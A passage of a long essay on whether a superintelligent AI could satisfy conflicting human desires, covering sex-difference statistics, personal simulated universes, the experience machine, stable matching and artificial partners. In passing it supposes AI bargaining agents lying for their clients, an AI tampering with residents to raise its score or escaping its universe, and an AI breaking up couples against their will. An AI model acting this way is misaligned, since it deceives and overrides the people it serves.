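| Cho and colleagues, Big Five | 0.68 | about 65% | 2% |

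The shares are calculated from the published differences using the formula for equal groups. The percentages of correct guesses in the top three rows are calculated by assuming bell curves, while those in the bottom two are the models' actual results. About 60 per cent of the people in the newer data were women, so always guessing "female" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

It is debatable which rows matter most for a very capable AI. Such an AI would presumably know more about people than a questionnaire can measure, which is a reason to prefer the corrected scores. But the correction depends on a statistical model of what the questionnaire measures, and the 11 per cent figure depends heavily on one trait.

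### The quarrel over the distance measure

Hyde said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new research into gender differences* (2012) that the method behind the 2012 result produces "uninterpretable results". In a longer comment, published in the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Controversy about average personality differences between men and women* (2012), she points out that D is based on whichever combination of traits makes the difference largest, so a long enough list of traits will produce a large difference. She also distrusts self-reports. For example, women report more anxiety than men, but a study of children having a needle inserted into a vein found no significant difference in distress between boys and girls.

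Gelman agrees that a long list of traits can add up to a large distance. Thirty independent traits with a difference of 0.2 on each produce a distance of 1.1. He still thinks the analysis is a reasonable description of the data, and finds it quite believable that men and women differ a lot on some set of traits. But he wants to see the same method applied to other groups. A large distance between the sexes would be less remarkable if the method gave similar distances between young and old, Democrats and Republicans, or parents and non-parents.

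Del Giudice and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They argue that D means the same thing as a difference on one trait, since a given value implies the same overlap between groups in either case. They also note that sex differences in aggression are about as large when researchers observe behaviour as when people rate themselves, and larger when people rate their peers. Self-reports may even hide differences, because a man who calls himself fairly sensitive may be comparing himself with other men.

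D measures how well a set of traits distinguishes men from women, and more traits naturally distinguish them better. But it is misleading to use D to suggest that sex explains most of what a person is like. Del Giudice (2017), in *Heterogeneity Coefficients for Mahalanobis’ D*, offers a better reason for considering traits together, which is that a trait may show itself differently depending on a person's other traits. Desires may work like this too. Someone who wants both adventure and children may need a quite different life from someone who wants only adventure. If so, we can't calculate the loss by adding up desires one at a time, and the shares in the table are only approximations. But this gives an AI at least as much reason to consider each person's own combination of desires as the average combination for their sex.

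### Which desires follow sex most closely

Preferences show what people want more directly than personality traits do. Men and women hardly differ on any of the five job preferences Hyde lists. The difference is 0.12 for earnings and 0.05 or less for security, challenge and power. Attitudes to casual sex differ much more, by 0.81, although reported sexual satisfaction barely differs. Replication Index's *Making Mountains Out of Molehills* (2025) gives about 1.0 for sex drive and about 1.5 for pornography use, which it counts, along with height, among the largest and most consistent sex differences. Del Giudice and colleagues cite typical differences of 0.8 to 1.5 for what people want in a partner, and about 1.2 for whether they prefer working with people or things.

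| What people want or do | Difference | Between-group share | Members closer to the other sex's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of earnings in a job | 0.12 | 0.4% | 48% |
| Attitudes to casual sex | 0.81 | 14% | 34% |
| Sex drive | about 1.0 | 20% | 31% |
| Working with people or with things | about 1.2 | 26% | 27% |
| Traits wanted in a partner | 0.8 to 1.5 | 14% to 36% | 34% to 23% |
| Pornography use | about 1.5 | 36% | 23% |

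The last two columns assume bell curves of equal width, which is a rough assumption for something like pornography use.

Desires concerning sex, partners and kinds of work follow a person's sex fairly closely, while preferences about pay and job security hardly do. Yudkowsky's example, how often people would like to have sex, is near the strong end. Even for that desire, about four-fifths of the variation is within each sex, and nearly a third of people are closer to the other sex's average than to their own. None of these desires comes near the 69 per cent of the earlier example. A 2012 analysis of 13,301 people, described in The Argument, tested whether men and women form two distinct clusters on 122 traits and behaviours. They did on some physical measures, such as strength and height, but on interest in casual sex, intimacy, success and science, people were spread along a continuum.

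The desire for a female partner probably does reach such a level. Suppose that 95 per cent of men are attracted only to women, 95 per cent of women are attracted only to men, and 5 per cent of each sex are attracted only to their own. The between-group share for this desire is then 81 per cent. But it would be odd to cite this desire in favour of separate worlds for men and women, since most people of each sex want a partner of the other.

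People may also be wrong about what they want in a partner. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick et al., 2025) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and compared their stated preferences (how much they say a trait matters to them) with their revealed preferences (how strongly the trait goes with liking an actual or potential partner). Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, and men underestimated it. Both sexes underestimated the importance of looks, women especially. Since women usually say they care more about earnings and men say they care more about looks, these errors make the sexes seem more different than they are. An AI that tailored partners to the stated preferences of the average man and the average woman would exaggerate the difference and please people less than predicted.

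Being watched can have a similar effect. In one meta-analysis that Hyde includes, men and women differed by 0.74 in how readily they helped others when someone was watching, and by 0.02 when nobody was. The meta-analysis measured behaviour, but people may well also adjust the desires they report when they are watched.

### Countries and values

*Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared people by country rather than by sex, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. It used three sets of surveys, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relations with others. The main exception was conformity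 values, which looked most like values shared within a culture but not between cultures.

These results show why the between-group share is not enough by itself to decide which kind of world would suit people. A low share can mean that people within each country want very different things, so that only individual worlds would fit them well, or that almost everyone wants the same thing, so that one shared world would do. Almost everyone seems to want some control over their own life, and an AI could build that into every world without asking where anyone comes from. How much conformity people want from those around them is more likely to differ by country. The wish to live among speakers of one's own first language must follow country more closely than any of the values in these surveys.

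### The wrong groups, and the wrong average

All these figures depend on which groups the researcher chose. Lewontin noticed that splitting the races more finely would have raised the share that race explained, and that the share would have been highest if he had called every population its own race. He also had to decide where to put peoples who fitted no category well, such as the Sami, who resembled Europeans in some blood groups and Asians in others. The Argument holds that class, education, religion or politics often reveals more about a person's values than gender does. It cites no study for this, but the claim is plausible, and a test of the kind Gelman proposed could check it.

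An AI can also ignore the familiar categories and sort people by the desire itself. If men and women differ by half a standard deviation on a single desire, giving each sex its own world removes 6 per cent of the loss. Putting everyone above the overall average in one world and everyone below it in the other removes about 64 per cent. When the sexes are three standard deviations apart, sorting by sex removes 69 per cent and sorting by the desire removes 75 per cent, so sex is then nearly as good a guide as the desire. With 40 independent desires, no way of dividing people between two worlds helps much, because a division that suits one desire does little for the other 39.

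Averages can also mislead when a group is split. Suppose half the members want to live alone and the other half want a household of nine. The average preference is a household of five, and if the AI builds the group's world around that number, nobody gets what they want. A single figure for the difference between two groups would not reveal this split.

Small average differences can also hide large differences in particular subgroups. In *Sex Versus*, the blogger Jacob Falkovich (2022) asked his readers what kind of relationship they were looking for and concluded that men and women differed only slightly. One commenter estimated from his chart that about twice as many men as women wanted only sex, and that about twice as many women as men were not looking for anyone. Both descriptions can be true of the same chart, because most people of both sexes were somewhere in between. However, one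 blog's readers are not a representative sample of people, and the commenter was judging by eye.

Merging different traits into one can hide group differences. Del Giudice and colleagues observe that men and women score almost alike on extraversion, because women score higher on its warmth component and men on its dominance component. A planner who looked only at extraversion would conclude that the same social life suits both sexes. Here a more detailed description reveals larger group differences, so an AI cannot assume that these differences will shrink as it learns more about people.

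The AI's need to use groups as evidence does fade. Knowing that someone is a woman shifts the best estimate of her sex drive by half a standard deviation from the overall average, but once the AI knows her own sex drive, her sex adds nothing to that estimate. An AI that can rebuild bodies and predict every argument a man will offer could presumably find out what each person wants. Groups would still matter where belonging to one is part of what a person wants. A Welsh speaker who wants neighbours to talk to in Welsh needs other Welsh speakers nearby, however well the AI knows that person's tastes.

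## Could each person be given a world of their own?

In the example with 40 desires, only individual worlds gave everyone what they wanted. But the Earth has no room for eight billion separate worlds, and some people want worlds that would break the laws of physics. A computer simulation could avoid both problems, so some writers on AI have suggested giving each person their own simulated world.

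### A universe per person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the fullest proposal. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, divides the task of building an AI that serves humanity's values into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes others will solve the first part. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, and cites Arrow's theorem among his reasons.

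He proposes skipping the second part by giving each person a simulated universe, so that no one's values have to be merged with anyone else's. A superintelligent AI runs each universe and keeps adjusting it to its resident's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be.

Robots could look after the resident's body in ordinary reality, or a computer could run a copy of the resident's mind. Yampolskiy would probably have residents forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that only their own minds are real. The universe need not be pleasant or fair. Someone could choose to be a king or a slave, or to face dangers that get harder as they improve. They could also undo actions they regret. If the AI running one universe fails, Yampolskiy expects the damage to stay inside that universe,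 though this is true only if the AI cannot get out.

Residents could visit other people's universes and pick up new values there, and two or more could live together if they agreed on values that suited them all. A shared universe would fit each of them less well than their own, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. The married couple at the lake could share a universe that is wrong for one of them for as long as both preferred that to living apart.

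Yampolskiy concedes several weaknesses. People with extreme preferences may want to stop others from living as they choose, and may sabotage those people's universes or the "base reality" that contains the computers running them. He thinks base reality would be easier to protect once most people had left it, but a superintelligent system would still have to run it and divide its resources. It is also unclear how living in a "fake" world would affect people, even if they could not tell. Any measure of how well a universe serves its resident would be hard to design and easy to abuse, so he has to assume that the AI won't tamper with the resident to get a better score.

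### Whom it would suit

Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is "strictly superior" for every possible agent that does not want others to be less well served. That condition seems to exclude only spiteful people. He is nearly right about people who care only about their own conditions, like Ann and Bob with their fruit. The only exceptions are people who already have all they want, because they gain nothing.

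But many people who wish nobody ill want things that depend on others. Stephen doesn't want Helen's life to go worse, but he wants her company, and he can't have it if she is happier in a universe without him. So he meets Yampolskiy's condition and may still be worse off under the scheme. The same is true of a teacher who wants real pupils, or a boat racer who wants to beat rivals who are trying to win. The right to leave ensures that Helen never has to do worse than she would in her own universe, but it gives Stephen only as much of her company as she is willing to share.

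The claim therefore needs the stronger condition that everything a person wants can exist inside that person's own universe. This excludes anyone who wants real company, wants to know or change the world outside, wants more of something than other people have, or cares how strangers live. Hardly anyone would meet the condition fully, but most people have many desires that would, such as those about noise, weather, scenery, food and how long to live. Giving each person a universe would completely settle conflicts over these desires, including the one about motorboats, as long as the people who want boats don't also want real opponents.

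### Private utopias as a minimum

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, made a more cautious proposal in 2021, in an online discussion of an essay by Wei Dai. Kosoy thinks that if we can find a reasonable way to combine people's values, the result should be at least as good as giving each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. Groups that agree could share one. Kosoy offers this as an easily imagined lower bound and expects the optimum to be better.

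The bound comes from treating the choice of a future as a bargain among everybody alive. If they fail to agree, everyone dies, which is what Kosoy expects from a badly built AI. No agreement can then leave anyone worse off than dead, but that is a very low minimum. To raise it, Kosoy favours a rule named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Each person's gain is measured as a fraction of the most they could have gained from any acceptable agreement, and the rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Kosoy believes that most people care little about what happens far away, so a private utopia would give nearly everyone a high fraction.

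People would have a reason to lie about what they want to get a better deal. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI "lawyer" to bargain for them, so that nobody loses out by being a poor negotiator. Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie. A lawyer could pretend that its client would rather die than accept a mediocre outcome, and if enough lawyers did this, no agreement would be possible. Kosoy accepted that the solution was not very satisfactory, and mentioned lie detectors and reading people's values directly from their brains as alternatives.

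Dai had two larger objections. The first was that competition for status, between people and between groups, makes up a huge part of human life, and it is hard to see how this could continue in isolated utopias. Kosoy answered that a private utopia can contain any number of people created by the AI. Kosoy's own would be full of interesting events, some of them bad, and Kosoy would be near the top in status and play an especially important part. Not everyone in the same world can have that position, so the people with lower status would have to be newly created.

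The other objection is that private utopias may contain far less good than the best possible future. Dai guessed that they lie about midway between human extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If extinction is worth 1 unit and the best future is worth 10³⁰, the midpoint is 10¹⁵, a thousand-trillionth of the best. A utilitarian would be almost as disappointed with that as with extinction. Kosoy replied that hardly anybody is a utilitarian, and that what matters is finding an outcome most people can accept. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but thinks something close to utilitarianism might turn out to be right, and wants a future that would not be a huge disappointment if it did.

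This problem is more serious if the first arrangement is permanent. Private utopias could be a starting point if people can change their minds later and enough resources remain. But if the AI hands out everything at the beginning, someone who later becomes a utilitarian can improve only their own share.

### Dividing the computing power

People could still compete for the energy and computers that simulated universes need. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes. Even one trillion would be more than a hundred for each person alive. But Yampolskiy also suggests that copies of a person, taken at different points in life, could each have a universe. If everybody wanted a thousand copies, they would need eight trillion universes, and some people would want far more than a thousand copies.

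Once computing power is scarce, the rules for combining welfare again lead to different results. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 units of computing power to divide. Ann's welfare is 10 times the square root of the units she gets, and Bob's is 20 times the square root of his, so he gets twice as much welfare from any given amount.

| The AI maximises | Ann's units | Bob's units | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare |
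|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 20 | 80 | 45 | 179 |
| The minimum | 80 | 20 | 89 | 89 |
| The product | 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |

Bob gets more welfare than Ann from the same number of units, so maximising the sum of their welfare gives him four times as many units as her, while maximising the minimum gives her four times as many as him. Maximising the product and applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both split the units equally in this case, which gives each person 71 per cent of the welfare they would get from all 100.

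To divide the units equally, the AI has to decide who counts. If Bob shares them with one other person, then copies himself, and the copy counts as a new person, Bob and his copy together get two-thirds. Kosoy avoids this by counting only the people who are alive when the AI starts. What happens to anyone who comes later, including copies, depends on what those people want for them. Nobody can then gain a larger share by copying themselves, but a conscious being created the next day has no claim of its own.

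### The other inhabitants

If the people Stephen meets in his universe are not conscious, they look and talk like friends but feel nothing and do not care about him. His friendships are then illusory, however much he enjoys them. If they are conscious, the friendships can be real, but he is again sharing a world with people who have their own desires, some of which will conflict with his.

This dilemma is hard to escape even by copying Helen. Kosoy's private utopias would rule out simulating anyone already alive without that person's consent. Even if Helen consented, a conscious and accurate copy would want what Helen wants, which may include living somewhere else. The AI could make the copy more devoted to Stephen, but every such change would make her less like Helen. Or it could reproduce only Helen's behaviour and leave out her inner life, but then Stephen would not be living with a conscious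 person.

A value maximiser would also have to decide how much the inhabitants' welfare counts. If a universe had one resident and 1,000 conscious neighbours, an AI that counted everyone equally would mostly fit the universe to the neighbours, because the resident would be less than a thousandth of the population. One that counted only the resident would let him mistreat them. Dai asked what would stop people from creating enemies to punish or inferiors to lord it over. Kosoy admitted that some private utopias might be bad in this way, but still preferred them to extinction.

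The AI might instead create conscious people who already want to play the parts the resident has in mind. If welfare consists of satisfied desires, a servant who wants above all to serve has a good life, and no conflict arises. Many people will find this worse than a conflict, because the AI has chosen the servant's desires for someone else's convenience. It also works badly for some relationships, such as rivalry at chess, because a real rival has to prefer winning to losing and so will sometimes be unhappy.

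It may be hard to tell which inhabitants have welfare at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a version of the desire theory on which an AI has a desire only if it is attracted to what it does, not merely disposed to do it. On that view, a simulated friend who only behaves as if he wanted to see Stephen has no desire that the AI could frustrate. But a friend who did want to see Stephen might behave identically, so Stephen could not tell the two apart by watching them.

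The dilemma is less serious for minor characters. Most people do not need the passers-by on a city street to have inner lives. Someone could share a universe with the few dozen real people they care about and let unconscious figures fill the rest. Conflicts within that small circle would remain, but there would be far fewer than in a world of eight billion people.

### Would people choose it?

A solitary universe whose resident has forgotten entering it closely resembles the "experience machine" that Nozick described in 1974. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have long used the example against hedonism,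 the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering.

Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84 per cent preferred reality. Among 1,642 philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would.

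But people may be reluctant to leave any life they are used to. In a 2010 experiment described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked the reverse question. Students imagined a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had been a simulation and offering to unplug them. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to return to reality. So did half of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with a study in which students were given either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to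 swap, although one would expect about half to have received the item they liked less. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk as another explanation, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the difference between 50 and 54 per cent is too small to be meaningful. His version also makes the machine the familiar option, which could bias people towards it. Weijers therefore asked 77 other students about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Fifty-five per cent thought he should choose the machine.

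Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone can value reality and still think a large gain in pleasure is worth more. He told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises the study for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, since Rowland asked for explanations and only one of the 73 said that the choice did not matter. A better objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters had a slight reason to choose it, in case they were wrong. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

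The machine also takes away real relationships. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew if they unplugged, and that wanting to avoid that loss is not a bias. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested how much relationships matter by asking people whether they should accept a permanent place in a very enjoyable machine that serves only one person, with simulated versions of their favourite people. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said they should. A second group of 101 were also told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept.

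| The choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or return to an undescribed reality | 24 students | 46% |
| Stay in the machine or return to wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Stay in the machine or return to prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 81 people online | 10% |
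| Enter a machine for one person | 140 people online | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 101 people online | 68% |

The last two rows matter most for a scheme that offers everybody a universe. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 would stay out while their family and friends stayed out, but go in once the others had gone. If the AI makes each person a separate offer, the keenest people leave first, which weakens their friends' reasons for staying. Some of the 26 could end up in solitary universes without being forced, even though they would have preferred everyone to stay. Visits would reduce this problem, but not remove it if the people who had left seldom wanted to visit.

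The AI need not apply the majority's answer to everyone, since it can let some people enter and others stay. The same survey in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many possible factors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, the AI should probably offer depressed people treatment before it takes their answer as final.

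### Is a simulated world fake?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real objects made of digital information. If someone in a simulation believes there is milk in the fridge, the belief can be true, because it is about the simulated milk in the simulated fridge. Chalmers distinguishes such worlds from Nozick's experience machine, which runs a program chosen in advance. People in an ordinary virtual world make their own decisions and can meet other people.

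*The Virtual Isn't Real* (2024) takes the opposite view and argues that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger, and that virtual objects are artifacts in the same way. Even the best simulation does not feed the body outside it, and the machine that runs it will eventually fail.

For a personal universe, the practical part of this argument seems stronger than the part about tigers. Someone who wants to swim in a warm sea may not care whether the water is digital, but should care who controls the computer. Chalmers's argument makes a digital sea easier to accept, but it does not make an unconscious digital figure a friend, because the figure may be a real object and still have no interest in anyone.

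### Purposes that need other people

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes his attempts to find purposes for people who want their efforts to make a real difference. In one scheme, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The pledge gives the climber a purpose, and the climb saves the first person from sadness. The reviewer, Scott Alexander, finds this a little gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, a sports competition that a whole community cares about.

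Neither version works in a universe with only one conscious resident. An unconscious figure cannot be sad, so the climber saves nobody from sadness, and an unconscious crowd does not care who wins. A resident who has forgotten entering the simulation might feel just as useful, but would be mistaken.

A person in a private universe could still have some of Bostrom's other purposes. For example, if a hard-working grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can grant that wish, and a descendant could do so even while living alone. But the descendant has to remember the actual grandmother. If the AI gives the descendant a new past to make the simulation convincing, it may erase the memory of her and, with it, that purpose.

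Alexander doubts that even sport would stay interesting if genetics and training were perfectly understood. A computer could predict how much each weightlifter would lift, and players with artificial bodies would win or lose depending on how good their bodies were. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where people could live without utopia's help, and Alexander likes this idea best. There, a climber who falls into a crevasse might really die. If the climber wants human companions who face the same danger, the AI has to find people who also want to go.

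## What happens when people desire one another?

A climber can set out with anyone else who wants to go. Love is harder to arrange, because people usually want a particular person, who has desires too. An AI that knows Stephen's desires perfectly can build him the right house in the right climate, but it cannot give him Helen's love unless Helen feels it. Friendship is much the same, although most people have several friends and so depend less on any one of them.

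Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* also mentions competition for partners, which can make a problem impossible to solve even when each person's part of it looks easy.

### Five men and five women

Suppose five men and five women each want a partner of the other sex and care only about how often they have sex. The men want it 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 times a week, and the women 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 times. Each person could find a partner who wants the same frequency, but no set of five couples suits all ten.

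To see why, we can subtract the woman's number from the man's in each couple and add up the five results. The total is always 4, because the men's numbers add up to 12, the women's to 8, and everyone belongs to exactly one couple. Dropping the minus sign from any negative result makes the total larger, so the gaps between partners add up to at least 4. That is an average of at least 0.8 per couple, which is the difference between the men's average of 2.4 and the women's 1.6.

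| Couples (his wish–her wish) | Exact matches | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 3–1, 3–1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1–1, 2–1, 3–1, 3–2, 3–3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1–3, 2–2, 3–1, 3–1, 3–1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Pairing people at random gives an average gap of 1.12, so even an AI with perfect knowledge of everyone's wishes could remove less than a third of the mismatch. It would also have to choose between making three couples perfectly happy and spreading the mismatch over more couples.

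An AI building individual worlds could ignore the average difference between men and women, but that difference causes mismatches when men and women pair with each other. Average sex drive, for example, differs by about one standard deviation between the sexes. If both sexes follow bell curves of equal width, partners in random couples would differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and even the best possible pairing would leave an average gap of 1, the full difference between the two averages. Two random people of the same sex would differ by about 1.1 on average, and pairing people with similar sex drives in a large group could bring that close to zero.

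The calculation assumes that the best partner is someone who wants the same amount. That is reasonable for sex or evenings at home, but someone who loves talking may do best with someone who would rather listen. Real couples also care about many things at once, and a partner with the right sex drive may be a poor match in other ways, so the gap on any one desire will usually be larger than the minimum.

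### Are same-sex couples happier?

If the difference between the sexes causes much of the trouble, same-sex couples should have less of it. Yudkowsky bet that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones, and added that a quick search seemed to confirm it. His readers suggested other possible reasons. Same-sex couples have no traditional script to follow, so they may work out arrangements that suit them better. Social pressure also pushes people towards heterosexual relationships and away from same-sex ones, so two women may have to want each other more than a man and a woman do before they become a couple.

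The closest available figures do not support the bet. *Sexual Satisfaction Among Sexual Minority and Heterosexual Middle-Aged and Older Adults* used nationally representative data on people aged 40 and over. It found that 56 per cent of heterosexual adults and 52 per cent of sexual-minority adults were satisfied or very satisfied with their sex lives. Sexual orientation had no significant effect after adjustment for other factors. If mismatched desires were spoiling sex for a large share of heterosexual couples, one would expect the sexual-minority adults to be clearly more satisfied.

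This test is indirect because it concerns sex rather than the relationship as a whole, and because the minority group includes single people and bisexual people, some of whom may have partners of the other sex. Hostility towards that group and a smaller choice of partners could also hide a real advantage for same-sex couples. *Sexual Satisfaction in Spanish Same-Sex Couples* describes possible strengths of these couples, including talking about feelings and paying attention to each other's desires. Heterosexual couples could learn to do both, so even if Yudkowsky won his bet, that would not show that men and women are better off apart.

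### Who ends up with whom

The ten people in the example cared only about a number, but most people want someone in particular. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to pair two equal groups when each person ranks everyone on the other side. It always produces a stable matching, meaning a pairing in which no two people would both rather have each other than their present partners. If the men make the offers, it works like this:

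1. Each man proposes to the woman he likes best.
2. Each woman with any offers keeps the one she likes best, for the time being, and turns down the rest.
3. Each man who has been refused proposes to the next woman on his list, and a woman may drop the man she was keeping for someone she prefers.
4. The procedure ends when every woman has one offer.

The result is stable because a man who prefers another woman to his partner has already asked her, and she turned him down for someone she liked more.

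Suppose Adam prefers Clara and Ben prefers Dora, while Clara prefers Ben and Dora prefers Adam. If the men propose, Adam asks Clara, Ben asks Dora, and the procedure ends at once, with both men getting their first choice and both women their second. If the women propose, Clara asks Ben, Dora asks Adam, and the women get their first choice instead. Both matchings are stable, so an AI cannot choose between them on stability alone.

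The same thing happens in groups of any size, as long as nobody's ranking contains ties. The stable matching that results when the men propose is the best one for every man and the worst for every woman. To prove the part about men, call two people possible partners if some stable matching pairs them. When the men propose, no woman ever turns down a possible partner. Suppose one did, and the first time it happens, Clara turns down Adam and keeps Ben. None of Ben's possible partners has refused him yet, so he prefers Clara to all the others. In a stable matching that pairs Adam with Clara, Ben would prefer Clara to his own partner, and Clara would prefer Ben to Adam. They would leave together, so the matching would not be stable, which is a contradiction. Every man therefore ends up with his favourite possible partner.

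The women's half follows from the men's. Suppose Clara gets Adam when the men propose, but some other stable matching gives her a man she likes less. Adam is also worse off in that matching, because Clara is his favourite possible partner. They would again leave together, so the matching cannot be stable.

This is a conflict between two groups, but it doesn't depend on men and women wanting different kinds of things. It would also arise between doctors and hospitals. The conflict disappears when only one stable matching exists. For example, if both men prefer Clara, and Clara prefers Ben, she turns Adam down and he asks Dora. The same couples form if the women propose. Adam's rival is Ben, and moving all the women to another planet would not help either man.

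Dividing people into two separate sides can even make matching them easier. Suppose four friends have to share two rooms. Eve would most like to share with Fay, Fay with Gwen, and Gwen with Eve, and all three put Hana last. Whoever shares with Hana is somebody else's first choice and would rather move, so every arrangement breaks up. Gale and Shapley knew of this problem. It could arise among friends of any sex, or among gay men looking for partners on a planet of their own.

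One reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement* concluded from the theorem that women who ask men out will get better partners. That is plausible, but the theorem compares all the women proposing with all the men proposing, and it assumes that refusals have no downside. Another reader pointed out that observing women who ask men out cannot show whether asking gets them better partners, because they may ask only when an unusually good man comes along.

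### Finding better partners

Some readers thought an AI could solve much of the problem by giving dating advice or acting as a matchmaker. It could help when people's tastes differ. If Adam is with Dora and Ben is with Clara, but all four would rather swap, introducing each person to the partner they prefer makes everyone better off. But if everyone ranks potential partners in the same order, one person can get a better partner only if someone else ends up worse off.

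A matchmaker that tries to maximize total welfare may also arrange couples who do not want to stay together. Suppose the four people's welfare depends on their partners as follows.

| Couples | Adam | Ben | Clara | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Clara, Ben and Dora | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Adam and Dora, Ben and Clara | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The sum, the minimum and the product are all highest when Adam is paired with Dora and Ben with Clara. But Adam and Clara would each gain a point by pairing with each other instead, which would leave Ben with 2. The AI can keep the higher total only by stopping them or persuading them not to. If it just introduces people and lets them choose, Ben ends up worse off because Adam and Clara are free to pair up.

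A reader of the Mars story proposed a variant based on this kind of conflict. The AI creates no one. It works out that everybody would be happier with someone else who already exists, breaks up every couple, forms new ones and moves former partners to different planets. Men and women can still live together. The reader wanted to separate the objections to the story, and the variant does this well because nobody in it has an artificial partner and the AI does not treat all men or all women alike. Anyone who still thinks the AI wrongs Stephen must object to its taking Helen from him against his will, however well it chooses her replacement.

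Another reader thought Stephen and Helen should accept the separation if they really love each other, since each would want the other to be happy. They could still grieve. But Stephen wants Helen's company as well as her happiness, so he can be glad for her and still have lost what he wanted most.

One commenter suggested having several partners, each of whom meets a different need. That could help someone who wants to dance with one person and talk philosophy with another. It cannot remove the shortage in the ten-person example, where the men want sex 12 times a week in total and the women want it 8 times, because sex between a man and a woman adds one to both totals. The commenter also wanted more people to be bisexual, which would work if all ten were willing to pair with either sex. Four of them want sex once a week, two want it twice and four want it three times, so everyone could have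 a partner who wants it equally often. But this would require changing whom people desire.

Figures on people already in non-monogamous relationships give no strong reason to expect such arrangements to make people much more satisfied. Among 693 heterosexual people in *Consensual Non-Monogamy (CNM)*, those in open, polyamorous or swinging relationships were about as satisfied as those in monogamous ones. Among 970 lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer people, the non-monogamous group was slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not significant on a second statistical test. These people had chosen their own arrangements, so we can't infer from the figures how anyone would fare in an arrangement that an AI chose.

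### Partners that feel nothing

An AI that cannot find enough suitable people could build artificial partners instead. Yudkowsky objects that unconscious partners would remove the most complex pleasure people have. When readers pressed him, he added that someone who sympathises with a partner that has no feelings is either deceiving himself or has changed what he values. Without that sympathy, he said, a person misses what lovers now share, as well as any closer bond that technology may allow, such as telepathy.

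One reader replied that an artificial partner need not be simple or easy. A chess computer is a real opponent even though it feels nothing, and the world's best player might find games against it more interesting than games against people. A person's ideal partner might be quite unlike any human being, so insisting on human partners could deprive people of an enormous amount. Someone else answered that a person who plays only against the computer never gets to play with friends.

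The chess argument seems a good reply to the worry about complexity, since a machine could be as complex as anyone liked. Another commenter doubted that romance is the most complex thing people do, and ranked parenting and politics above it. But the chess argument doesn't answer the worry about sympathy. A chess player mostly wants a good game, while a lover usually wants the other person to be happy too, and a partner that feels nothing can't be happy.

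Several readers saw no need to choose between human and artificial partners. One compared artificial partners to pornography, which he thought sad as a substitute for all human relationships but harmless as an occasional extra. The ten-person example supports this view. If the couples stay together and artificial partners supply only what is missing, four encounters a week are enough to close every gap, without replacing everybody's partner as the AI on Mars did. Some people would mind their partner using an artificial one, though, and their feelings matter too.

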